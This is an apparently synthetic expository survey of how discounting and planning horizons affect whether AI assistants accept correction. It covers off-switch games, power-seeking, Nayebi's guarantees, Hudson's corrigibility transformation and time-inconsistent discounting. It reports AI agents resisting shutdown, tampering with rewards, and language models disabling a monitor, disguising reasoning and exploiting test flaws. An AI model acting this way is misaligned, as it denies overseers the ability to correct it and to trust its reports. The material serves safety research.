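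Many assistants would be partly uncertain whether their plan is right. Suppose the plan earns 1 per step if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the assistant thinks it is right with probability p = 0.9. At step 10, a manager with error rate e decides whether the plan continues. Compared with carrying on regardless, letting the manager decide changes the expected reward per step by 1 − p − e, which here is 0.1 − e.

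| Discount factor | Multiplier | Value of the decision if the manager errs 2% of the time | Value if the manager errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | +0.28 | −0.35 |
| 0.95 | 12 | +0.96 | −1.2 |
| 0.99 | 90 | +7.2 | −9.0 |

With costs of 5, the assistant neither waits nor resists at a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95. At 0.99, it waits for the reliable manager and resists the unreliable one.

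Whether the assistant defers can depend on γ if it has another way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Suppose the reliable manager's decision at step 10 is final, but the assistant could learn the right quarters from the company's accounts at step 50. Staying in control until then is better if 0.1γ⁵⁰ exceeds 0.08γ¹⁰, which requires γ above about 0.994. At γ = 0.99 the assistant prefers the manager's decision, but at γ = 0.999 it prefers to wait for the accounts by a margin of 16, so it would accept a loss of 5 to keep the manager from deciding.

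### Patience and power-seeking

In 2021, Turner and co-authors argued that most goals give a sufficiently patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would leave it with one possible future instead of many.

In a small invented example, a more patient agent avoids shutdown for more of its possible goals. The agent can shut down for good, or it can enter a room with three exits, each leading to a different permanent state. Every state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. With γ close to 0, the agent compares only shutdown with the room, so it avoids shutdown for half of all possible goals. With γ close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the three permanent states, so it avoids shutdown for three-quarters of them. If the room had 99 exits, this patient agent would avoid shutdown for 99% of possible goals.

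Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion without averaging over goals. In Nayebi's model, the agent receives zero reward forever after shutdown, so it resists whenever continuing has positive value. The agent can also tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. If the largest real reward is 1, tampering gains the agent more than 10 at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and more than 100 at 0.99. Tampering is the best choice at every discount factor, so a lower γ would prevent it only if tampering took some effort.

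Both arguments are about agents that already know their reward function and learn nothing from an order to stop. A longer horizon does make this kind of fixed-goal assistant more likely to resist. The arguments don't apply to an assistant that treats the order as evidence of what it should be doing, as long as it trusts the person's judgment.

### Where deference breaks down

An assistant can be uncertain about its goal and still have the wrong beliefs. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that deference in the off-switch game can fail if designers misspecify what the robot believes about the person's preferences. Suppose the sales assistant is wrongly certain that "quarterly" means calendar quarters. It then expects to learn nothing from a manager who is right 98% of the time, and to lose 0.02 per step from the manager's mistakes. At γ = 0.99 this loss totals 1.8, which is less than the 5 it would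 lose by resisting. At γ = 0.999 the total is 20, so the assistant resists even though its objective is still to help.

A second problem arises when the game has many rounds. Suppose the manager rejects the assistant's first plan and orders it to shut down. If the assistant thinks the order reflects only on that plan, it still has a reason to stay on and propose another. Suppose the other plan has a 50% chance of earning 1 per step, and the manager would block it otherwise. Staying on is then worth 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99, while shutting down is worth 0. Giving the manager a third reply, which rejects the plan but keeps the assistant running, removes this incentive, because the assistant can then infer from a shutdown order that no other plan is worth trying.

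Deference can also fail when the assistant has information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files on a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

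| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether it has written legacy or modern code. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and refuse on version 1.0.

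Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can ask less often when the user knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit, but asks about only one of the two types of code when the user sees the full version number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because the pair can coordinate more precisely. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also reduce how often it asks. However, if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, always asking is among the best policies.

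In these examples, the assistant avoids oversight because doing so raises a payoff it shares with the person. Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, so avoiding oversight could still be harmful. Their game has a single round, but if the pair faced a new file-deletion task at every step, the extra 0.75 per round would add up to 7.5 at γ = 0.9 and 75 at γ = 0.99, so a more patient assistant would have more reason to learn when not to ask.

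### The price of attention

Garber and colleagues assume that answering a question takes the person no effort. In the Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati account for this effort by lowering the shared reward each time the assistant asks or the person oversees.

In the lava grid world, a check carries a total penalty of 0.2 and an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, so a check is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of immediately preventing an unsafe action. Discounting makes early checks harder to justify. With a discount factor of γ, a check that is certain to prevent an unsafe action n steps later is worthwhile only if 50γⁿ exceeds 0.2, which limits n to 52 at γ = 0.9 and 549 at γ = 0.99.

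Overman and Bayati prove that if a human and an AI assistant can avoid unsafe actions altogether, the safe policy that uses the least attention is stable. Neither party can reduce the attention used by changing only its own behaviour, unless it gives up safety. The proof measures attention as a discounted sum, so an impatient pair prefers to postpone checks for as long as it safely can.

Other guarantees weaken as the horizon grows. When the two rewards are identical, the assistant can't gain by acting without asking unless the person gains too. If each party's reward differs from a common one by up to κ per step, a switch to acting without asking that benefits the assistant can leave the person worse off by as much as 4κ/(1−γ). For κ = 0.1, this limit is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99. The limit on how much oversight can reduce task performance also grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Both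 limits describe worst cases. When Overman and Bayati gave their grid-world learners unequal penalties, the learners intervened at different rates but still avoided every unsafe action.

In the model, the person can't override an assistant that doesn't ask, so safety depends entirely on the assistant's incentive to ask. The model is therefore most informative about cooperative assistants, since a fixed-goal assistant with a different reward could stop asking.

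### Nayebi's guarantees over many steps

Nayebi's ranked objectives guarantee deference in one round, but over many rounds the guarantee depends heavily on the discount factor. Nayebi allows for an assistant that has learned its objectives imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Over T rounds, the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

ε·C·(1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))

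Here C depends on how far apart the weights on the objectives are. The error ε is the planning error plus 4/(1−γ) times the error in the learned objectives.

The sum grows quickly because the planner's accuracy is a limit on the total discounted reward it may lose. A violation at step t adds only γ^t times its undiscounted loss to that total, so a planner can commit a violation at a late step and stay within the limit.

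| Discount factor | Sum over 40 rounds | Sum over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 339,000 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 171 |

A higher γ makes the sum smaller but makes another condition harder to meet. The margin by which deferring beats not deferring must exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, which is up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest possible reward in a round. Nayebi calculates that, even in the most favourable case, the weights can meet this condition only when γ is below one-third.

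The ranking of the objectives lowers this limit further. The smallest margin is at most the weight on the fourth objective, avoiding irreversible changes. The largest possible reward includes that weight and the weights on the other three safety objectives, which are at least as large, so it is at least four times the smallest margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one-ninth, which means the assistant gives little weight to anything past the next step. For higher values, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards. Shrinking every reward by the same factor wouldn't be enough, because the margins would shrink too.

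Nayebi also tracks gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and tends to rise after risky actions. Even if the assistant never breaks a rule, the long-run theorem guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 within 40 rounds is at most 99%. This is much weaker than the one-round result, although an actual assistant might do far better than the theorem guarantees.

A limited horizon is more helpful for inspection. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever resist correction. An inspector can still simulate the agent many times for a fixed number of steps and count the violations. But an agent passes the test in Nayebi's proof if its estimated violation rate is below 25%, so the test would miss an agent that resists only occasionally.

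### When a robot takes a correction too literally

An assistant may be patient, uncertain and willing to defer, and still fail to understand what the person is telling it. Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example, introduced earlier, shows how this happens. Two blocks are already stacked. The right shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the wrong shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and the robot places the last.

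A literal robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. As calculated earlier, it can raise its probability for the right shape from b to at most 2b/(1+b). With b = 0.2, the maximum is one-third, so after a side block the robot adds a top block and completes the wrong shape. If the person places a block on top in protest, the robot becomes certain of the wrong shape and completes it with a side block.

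The ceiling disappears if the robot treats the move as a deliberate signal. It then imagines a person who knows how a literal robot would react, with some randomness in that reaction. A person who wants the wrong shape could start with either block. A top block leaves the literal robot no doubt about the shape, but after a side block it might mistakenly add another. With b = 0.2 and a moderately random robot, starting on top is worth 1.76 to this person and starting at the side 1.32. People who want the wrong shape should therefore start on top, so a side block can only mean the right shape. The robot's probability for the right shape then rises to 1, whatever it believed before.

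Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible teamwork over the whole task if the game meets two conditions. Every goal must have its own signal, and the pair must still be able to do as well after signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In the block example, the side block is both a signal and a useful step. When a signal takes extra effort, the person has to decide whether it is worth giving, and their discount factor δ matters again.

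The result also assumes that people choose their signals almost perfectly. With b = 0.2, the robot reaches the right conclusion only if people who want the other shape start at the side less than about a quarter as often as people who want the shape that a side start signals. With b = 0.01, the limit is about a hundredth. If someone who wants the other shape places a side block without thinking, a robot that is sure people signal will build the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fisac argue that treating moves as signals still gives people more control over the outcome. Their evidence comes from calculations on the block example, so it doesn't show how well people would learn the convention.

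In a longer task, the ceiling would delay a change of mind rather than prevent it. If the person could keep making moves that are twice as likely under the right goal, each move would double the odds of that goal. A literal robot that started at b = 0.01 would need seven such moves to change its mind, while a robot that reads signals would need one. At γ = 0.9, a benefit seven steps away keeps 48% of its value, and one a single step away keeps 90%. Better interpretation can therefore partly substitute for a longer horizon.

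### Taking the horizon out of the calculation

If patience can lead to resistance, a designer could try to build an assistant whose willingness to accept correction doesn't depend on γ. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), such an agent compares only trajectories of equal length, so it won't give anything up to make its own trajectory longer.

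Suppose the sales job ends at step 10 if the manager stops it and at step 40 otherwise, and blocking the manager's messages reduces the assistant's reward by 1. An ordinary patient assistant might accept that loss for the chance of thirty more steps of reward. Thornley's agent compares only jobs of the same length. Blocking reduces the reward by 1 at either length, so the agent doesn't block at any discount factor.

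Hudson notes that this indifference can reduce performance. For example, if the assistant's laptop were about to run out of power at step 10, the agent would have no reason to look for a charger. Hudson mainly objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain. It could therefore do things now that would be useful only if it kept running after the manager told it to stop.

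Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation, converts almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. It has four parts:

1. The designer gives the agent a free way to refuse updates.
2. The designer sets the agent's discount factor to zero, so that it cares only about its immediate reward.
3. The immediate reward for an action is the predicted long-run value of that action under the original goal, calculated as if the agent refused all updates.
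4. The agent receives a small bonus for accepting updates.

The agent still makes far-sighted choices because the prediction uses the original γ. But its reward doesn't depend on what actually happens after the current step, so it gains nothing by refusing an update to protect its goal, and it would lose the bonus.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown signal. A button off the direct path disables the signal. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the target is worth 10 and is five steps away, the button adds two steps, the signal comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the agent's options have these values:

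| Behaviour | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designer only removes its ability to refuse, it presses the button whenever γ² is greater than one-half (γ above about 0.71), so here a longer horizon makes the agent resist. Under the transformed goal, the agent goes directly and accepts.

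Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include preserving itself, and that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The agent also needs accurate predictions of long-run value. Finally, other ways of blocking updates must reduce the value it achieves at least slightly, because otherwise it would have no reason to avoid, for example, disabling the manager's messages.

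In Hudson's grid-world test of shutdown, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents with standard rewards or fixed rewards for accepting updates almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this plan in their reasoning. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told they could, but only 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

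The models still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The language-model result also comes from prompt instructions, so it doesn't show that training on the transformed goal would work as well.

The transformation also gives the agent no reason to prepare for a late correction, because it calculates rewards as if the agent will refuse every update. In the delayed specification game, by contrast, the value of an action includes what the assistant could achieve after the manager reveals the goal. A transformed sales assistant would accept the message about fiscal quarters at step 10, but it might already have deleted the monthly figures needed to act on that message.

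## Discounting that is inconsistent over time

The discount factors so far have all been constant. A manager with a constant δ who decides on Monday that a review is worth doing on Tuesday will still think so on Tuesday. Many people instead plan to check the assistant's work tomorrow, then put it off when tomorrow comes. Economists call this time-inconsistent discounting, because the plan that is best today stops being best later, even though the person has learned nothing new. Similarly, an assistant that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can keep planning to stop for a correction and never do it.

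### Three discount functions

The constant discount factors used so far give exponential discounting, with weights of δ^t. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

When β is below 1, anything after the present loses a fixed share of its value, and the remaining value shrinks exponentially with delay. Laibson used this version to study saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) because it keeps the main feature of the hyperbolic curve and is almost as easy to work with as the exponential one.

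| Discounting | Weight at 1 step | Weight at 10 steps | Fall over the first step | Fall from step 10 to step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 10% | 10% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 50% | 8% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 51% | 2% |

Discounting that is steepest at short delays makes people change their minds as payments get closer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day reproduces this. It makes $110 in 31 days worth $3.44 today, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days, but it makes $110 tomorrow worth only $55, less than $100 today.

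According to Laibson, Strotz (1955) was the first economist to formalize a theory of commitment, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz showed that people who don't discount exponentially will want to restrict their own future choices. As an example, he said he took his own annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine and gave up the interest.

### The procrastinating corrector

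Suppose the manager could review the assistant's reporting conventions. The review takes effort worth 6 on the day and later yields a benefit worth 10. The manager gives everything after today a weight of 0.5 and doesn't discount otherwise (β = 0.5, δ = 1). On Monday, a review on Tuesday is worth

0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2

because the effort and the benefit both lie in the future. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, and the same review is worth

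0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1

So the manager plans the review on Monday, drops it on Tuesday and plans it again for Wednesday, when the same thing happens.

A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal. If the manager had δ = 0.5 and the benefit came a day after the review, a review today would also be worth −1, but a review tomorrow would be worth −0.5, so the manager would never plan one. Whether a present-biased person thinks a correction is worth giving depends on when they consider it.

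Making the review easier may not help on its own. If the review took an effort of 4, doing it today would be worth +1 but doing it tomorrow would be worth +3, so the manager would still wait. The assistant would also have to remove the option of waiting, for example by announcing that it will send the report at noon, so that the manager has to choose between a review worth +1 and no review at all.

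### Naive and sophisticated people

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes naive people with this bias, who believe they will carry out their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee that they won't. The naive manager postpones the review indefinitely, because tomorrow always looks better. The sophisticated manager realizes on Monday that Tuesday's review won't happen and looks for a way to commit to it. On Monday, a guaranteed Tuesday review is worth 2, so the manager will accept any loss smaller than 2 to secure it. They might tell the assistant to stop work on Tuesday morning until they have looked at its conventions. If no commitment is available, the sophisticated manager doesn't do the review either, because doing it is always worth −1 on the day itself.

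A commitment must also be hard to undo on Tuesday, because the manager will cancel the review if it takes only one click. Laibson's model suggests that a short delay can be enough to prevent this. People in the model can hold an asset whose sale takes one period to complete, so they can't spend the proceeds on impulse. Suppose the manager must likewise cancel a review at least a day ahead. On Monday, Tuesday's review is still worth +2, so the manager keeps it, and by Tuesday it is too late to cancel.

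O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the effort is immediate, even a slight bias can badly hurt naive people, but it does little harm to sophisticated ones. Suppose β is 0.9, the review takes an effort of 6, and each day without it adds 0.5 in damage that the manager will feel later. The manager counts a review today as 6 and one tomorrow as 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85. The naive manager puts it off each day because waiting seems better by 0.15, and after twelve days the damage equals the effort of the review. The sophisticated manager would accept a delay of one day but not two, because 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 is more than 6, so the review happens within a day.

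A deadline limits the damage to naive people. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person. An unbiased person writes the report in the first week. With β = 0.5, a naive person writes it in the fourth and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that in week 3 they would put the report off until week 4. They write it in week 2 instead, because losing 5 immediately seems better than losing 13 later, which they discount to 6.5.

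Foresight can also make things worse when the reward is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin reuse the same numbers for someone with one free cinema ticket, and the same reasoning applies to a manager who can accept the assistant's draft now or let it improve the draft for another week. If the four weekly drafts are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on the day of acceptance, an unbiased manager waits for the last. A naive manager accepts the third, because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated manager foresees this and would therefore accept the second draft, because 5 now beats half of 8. Foreseeing that too, the manager accepts the first draft, because 3 now beats half of 5.

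Real people seem to be a mixture of sophisticated and naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, since naive people would see no need for them. But they also point out that people repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow.

### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which kinds of discounting avoid these reversals. They let an agent's weights change with its age, so that at time k a reward at time t has weight d^k_t. The agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

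d^k_t = α_k · d¹_t for every t ≥ k

For an agent to plan consistently over time, its weights at any later time must be proportional to its original weights over the remaining future. Proportional weights are enough because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan scores best. They are also necessary because, if the ratio between two weights changes with time, there is always a pair of rewards that the agent ranks one way at first and the other way later.

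The procrastinating manager fails this test. On Monday, the manager gives Tuesday and Wednesday a weight of 0.5 each. On Tuesday, the manager gives Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday a weight of 0.5.

Strotz had already shown that if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. If the weight can depend on the date, other kinds can be consistent too. For example, an assistant that counts every reward up to step 40 in full and ignores everything after it isn't an exponential discounter, but its plans are consistent because the deadline stays at step 40 as the work goes on.

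### A look-ahead window that moves

An assistant that always looks two steps ahead breaks the condition, because it ignores step 3 when it is at step 1 but counts step 3 in full when it reaches step 2.

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly inconsistent discounting can turn out with an example that we can apply to pausing for correction. Suppose the assistant can pause once to let the manager correct its work. Pausing is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, because there is more to check each time. Carrying on gives no reward. At step 1 the assistant compares 1/2 with 2/3 and plans to pause at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and plans to pause at step 3. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never pauses and never gets any reward. An assistant with exponential discounting pauses at step 3 if γ = 0.9, and at step 9 or 10, which are equally good,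 if γ = 0.99.

The tree-search planners described earlier also look a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for chess-like games do the same and rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games keep rewarding a player slightly more for waiting. Office work could be riskier, since one more database query often makes a draft slightly more worth checking.

Discounting inside the window limits the harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound what an agent can lose by changing its plans, as measured by its original weights. The bound adds up the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. For an assistant with γ = 0.9, a window of 44 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound is about 0.2 out of a possible total of nearly 10. With a window of five steps, it is 4.8, which is more than the possible total of 4.1 and so gives no useful limit.

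### An equilibrium among future selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat each of its future selves as a different player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter give a small example, which we again adapt to the sales assistant. By its present weights, finishing the report now is worth 8. Starting a longer version is worth 9 if the assistant pauses for correction at the next step, and 5 if it doesn't. But by the weights it will use at the next step, skipping the pause is worth 9 and pausing only 6. An assistant that foresees it would skip the pause should finish now, because by its present weights 8 is better than 5.

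This way of reasoning leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no single self can gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discounted value of the far future shrinks to zero. They first cut the game off after a fixed number of steps, where working backwards from the end always finds an equilibrium. They then show that, as the cut-off grows, some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium of the endless game.

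There can be several equilibria, which may differ in value. The assistant with the two-step window has two. In one it is willing to pause at odd-numbered steps and in the other at even-numbered steps, so it gets 1/2 or 2/3. An equilibrium can also be poor by the weights the agent holds at any time. The sophisticated manager who accepts the first draft gets 3, although waiting for the last draft would have been worth 6.5 even by that day's weights. Finding an equilibrium also requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter see the multiple equilibria as a further reason to use consistent weights.

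*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines another option, the resolute policy, which sticks to the plan that was best at the start. In its example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. People can't become resolute just by deciding to, but a designer can make an assistant resolute by fixing its discount weights when the job begins.

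### Why the Bellman equation needs exponential discounting

Inconsistent discounting also undermines the usual way of computing plans. Most methods rely on the Bellman equation, which builds the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

The planner values the next state as if it had already arrived there, then multiplies by γ to get the present value. This works only if the same number converts every reward. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the rewards one and two steps away have weights of 1/2 and 1/3 now. At the next step, the same rewards have weights of 1 and 1/2. To convert these back to present weights, the planner would have to multiply the first by 1/2 and the second by 2/3.

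*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) traces inconsistency over time to two separate properties of discounting. Let D(s,t) be the weight at time s of a reward at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s,t) = D(s,u) × D(u,t) for every time u between s and t, and time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties. Hyperbolic discounting with weight 1/(1 + t − s) is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, because the weight for a two-step delay is 1/3, while two one-step weights multiply to 1/4.

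Ko and Huh's abstract states that losing either property breaks standard dynamic programming, but according to their main text, the recursion still works if discounting keeps only the multiplicative property, though the planner has to compute a separate value for each state at each date. The Bellman equation therefore needs exponential discounting only when weights depend on delay alone. The multiplicative property is another form of Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so an assistant with a fixed deadline at step 40 can still plan by working backwards from it. According to *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an agent with exponential discounting can get the best value without randomizing, provided that a best action exists in every state.

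For the other cases, Ko and Huh propose a method that avoids the recursion. At each decision, it simulates many futures and discounts them from that moment to choose the current action. When multiplicativity fails, its target is the equilibrium among future selves. In an investment problem with hyperbolic discounting, its average error in how much to consume was about 0.003, compared with 0.06 for the best competing method and 0.47 for PPO, the standard learning algorithm mentioned earlier. The method needs a simulator that shows how small changes in the current state affect later rewards, which designers are unlikely to have for a manager's reactions to a sales report.

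### What a correction reveals about the person

A correction from a present-biased manager is also evidence of a more serious mistake than one from an unbiased manager, and silence is weaker evidence that the work is right. Suppose the assistant is about to send the report, so the manager must correct it now or never, and correcting it takes an effort of 6. An unbiased manager speaks up if the benefit exceeds 6, but a present-biased manager with β = 0.5 speaks up only if it exceeds 12.

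The manager's plans provide some of the missing information. If the manager schedules a review for tomorrow, its benefit must exceed 6, because the bias affects the effort and the benefit equally when both are in the future. If tomorrow is the last chance and the manager then skips the review, the benefit must be between 6 and 12. An assistant that assumed no bias would see these two choices as contradictory and have to treat one as a random error.

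Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that makes inferences of this kind. It compares many possible people, who may be unbiased, naive or sophisticated and may hold false beliefs, and works out which of them would probably have acted as the observed person did. In one test, a diner walks through a small town three times, eating at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, the diner takes a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. The program put the probability that the diner prefers the café at 0.59, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. A model that assumes the diner has no present bias infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

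Evans and colleagues also put the question to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this is not a clear majority, but it is far from the answer that simply counting meals would give. Context made a large difference in their other experiments. People who had already seen the diner choose the café gave temptation as the most plausible reason for going to the doughnut shop. People who knew nothing about the diner more often suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer shop. Similarly, a manager who skips a review may not have known it was due.

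Even unlimited observations of someone's choices may not settle what they want. Suppose a manager gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and the assistant sees how often the manager skips a review whose benefit comes a day later. If the review has an effort of 6 and a benefit of 10, it is worth −1 to the manager today. If it has an effort of 2 and a benefit of 2, it is also worth −1. The manager will skip it equally often in both cases, even if there is some randomness in the choice. If the manager weighted both days equally, the review would be worth +4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the manager would have a reason to regret skipping it only in the first case.

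Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is almost universal in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. It arises whenever the learner tries to infer what the person would choose under a discount function that treats the first step of delay differently, even if the learner has the person's exact discount function. The assistant could therefore predict the manager's behaviour perfectly and still be unable to infer what the manager would want without the bias.

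The theorem allows any rewards, but if the assistant already knows that a review takes an effort of 6, it can tell the two managers apart. Evans and colleagues also limit the possible preferences in advance, which is partly why their program can reach a conclusion from three meals. The assistant's conclusions about an impatient manager are then no more reliable than those starting assumptions.

### A cautious model of an impatient person

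Sometimes the assistant only needs to predict whether the manager will give in. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, study an AI system that nudges a person who may settle for a nearby distraction instead of a distant goal. The roles are reversed in the manager's case, but an assistant deciding when to remind the manager of a review faces a similar problem.

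Moore and colleagues replace the person's hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting, using a discount factor of 1/(1+k). Both reduce value by the same proportion over the first step of delay, but exponential discounting reduces it by a larger proportion over every later step. The replacement therefore never overestimates how strongly the person prefers the distant goal.

Suppose k = 1, and the manager can accept a flawed draft now or wait three steps for a correct report worth 1. The report is worth 1/4 to the manager now, but the stand-in values it at 1/8. If the draft is worth 0.3, both the manager and the stand-in prefer it to waiting, so the assistant is right to send a reminder. If the draft is worth 0.2, the manager would wait anyway, but the stand-in still prefers the draft, so the assistant sends an unnecessary reminder. Using the stand-in can therefore lead to unnecessary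 reminders, but it never causes the assistant to omit a needed one.

Moore and colleagues prove this for problems in which actions have predictable results, the person doesn't choose at random, and no effort is needed along the way. The proof also requires the AI system to assume that its nudges work as well as possible. An older approximation, which uses a discount factor of e^(−k) and would value the report at only 0.05, has the same guarantee but leads to more unnecessary nudges.

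The experiments dropped several of these assumptions. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with 8 to 20 states, the AI system had to learn how the environment worked while deciding when to nudge. The stand-in earned more reward than a hyperbolic model that used the person's true k. The stand-in missed some necessary nudges, but the hyperbolic model missed more, even though it predicted the person's valuations more accurately. When the researchers gave the hyperbolic model the true dynamics, it did as well as a system that knew everything, so its worse performance came from errors in the learned model of the environment. As with the shortened horizons described earlier, a deliberately less accurate discount factor partly protected against those errors.

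The experiments used only simulated people, whose preferences never reversed over time the way the procrastinating manager's do. Moore and colleagues leave open whether an exponential model could help plan commitments for someone like the manager.

### Which self to heed

On Monday, the manager tells the assistant to insist on Tuesday's review, but on Tuesday the manager tells it to skip the review and carry on. The assistant can't follow both corrections.

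O'Donoghue and Rabin would favor Monday's preference. They judge a person's choices from an imaginary earlier day on which there is nothing to decide and all later days count equally. By this standard the review is worth +4. A stricter test would call one outcome better only if the person prefers it on every day, but O'Donoghue and Rabin object that this test often cannot rank two outcomes even when the person's preference differs on only one day. They also cite the economist George Akerlof, who treats the long-run preferences as the true ones and the extra weight on today's effort as a kind of illusion. Laibson argues that financial products that give people instant access to their savings may leave them worse off by removing a useful commitment. An assistant that drops any check whenever the manager asks could have the same effect.

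One reason to follow Tuesday's instruction is that the manager's long-run self never has to do the work. People who make present-biased choices often don't regard them as errors, and it isn't obvious that anyone else should. Skalse and Abate's theorem also means that an assistant can't reliably infer the manager's long-run wishes from behaviour alone. An assistant that overrules the current instruction in favour of a wish it has inferred could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any correction.

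This objection is much weaker when the person has stated the commitment explicitly, because the assistant doesn't have to infer it. A designer could therefore have the assistant follow Monday's instruction when the person tries to skip the review on Tuesday, but always obey an order to stop, even if it conflicts with an earlier instruction. Stopping by mistake usually loses some work, whereas ignoring a genuine order to stop could cause irreversible harm.

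### Temptation, risk and poor forecasts

Whether to follow a person's Monday or Tuesday preference also depends on why people discount as they do. Temptation is one explanation, but some apparent present bias may be a sensible response to risk. Moore and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Peter Sozou about a person who might lose a future reward at any moment but doesn't know how high the risk is. If the possible levels of risk follow an exponential distribution, the person's weights on future rewards are exactly hyperbolic.

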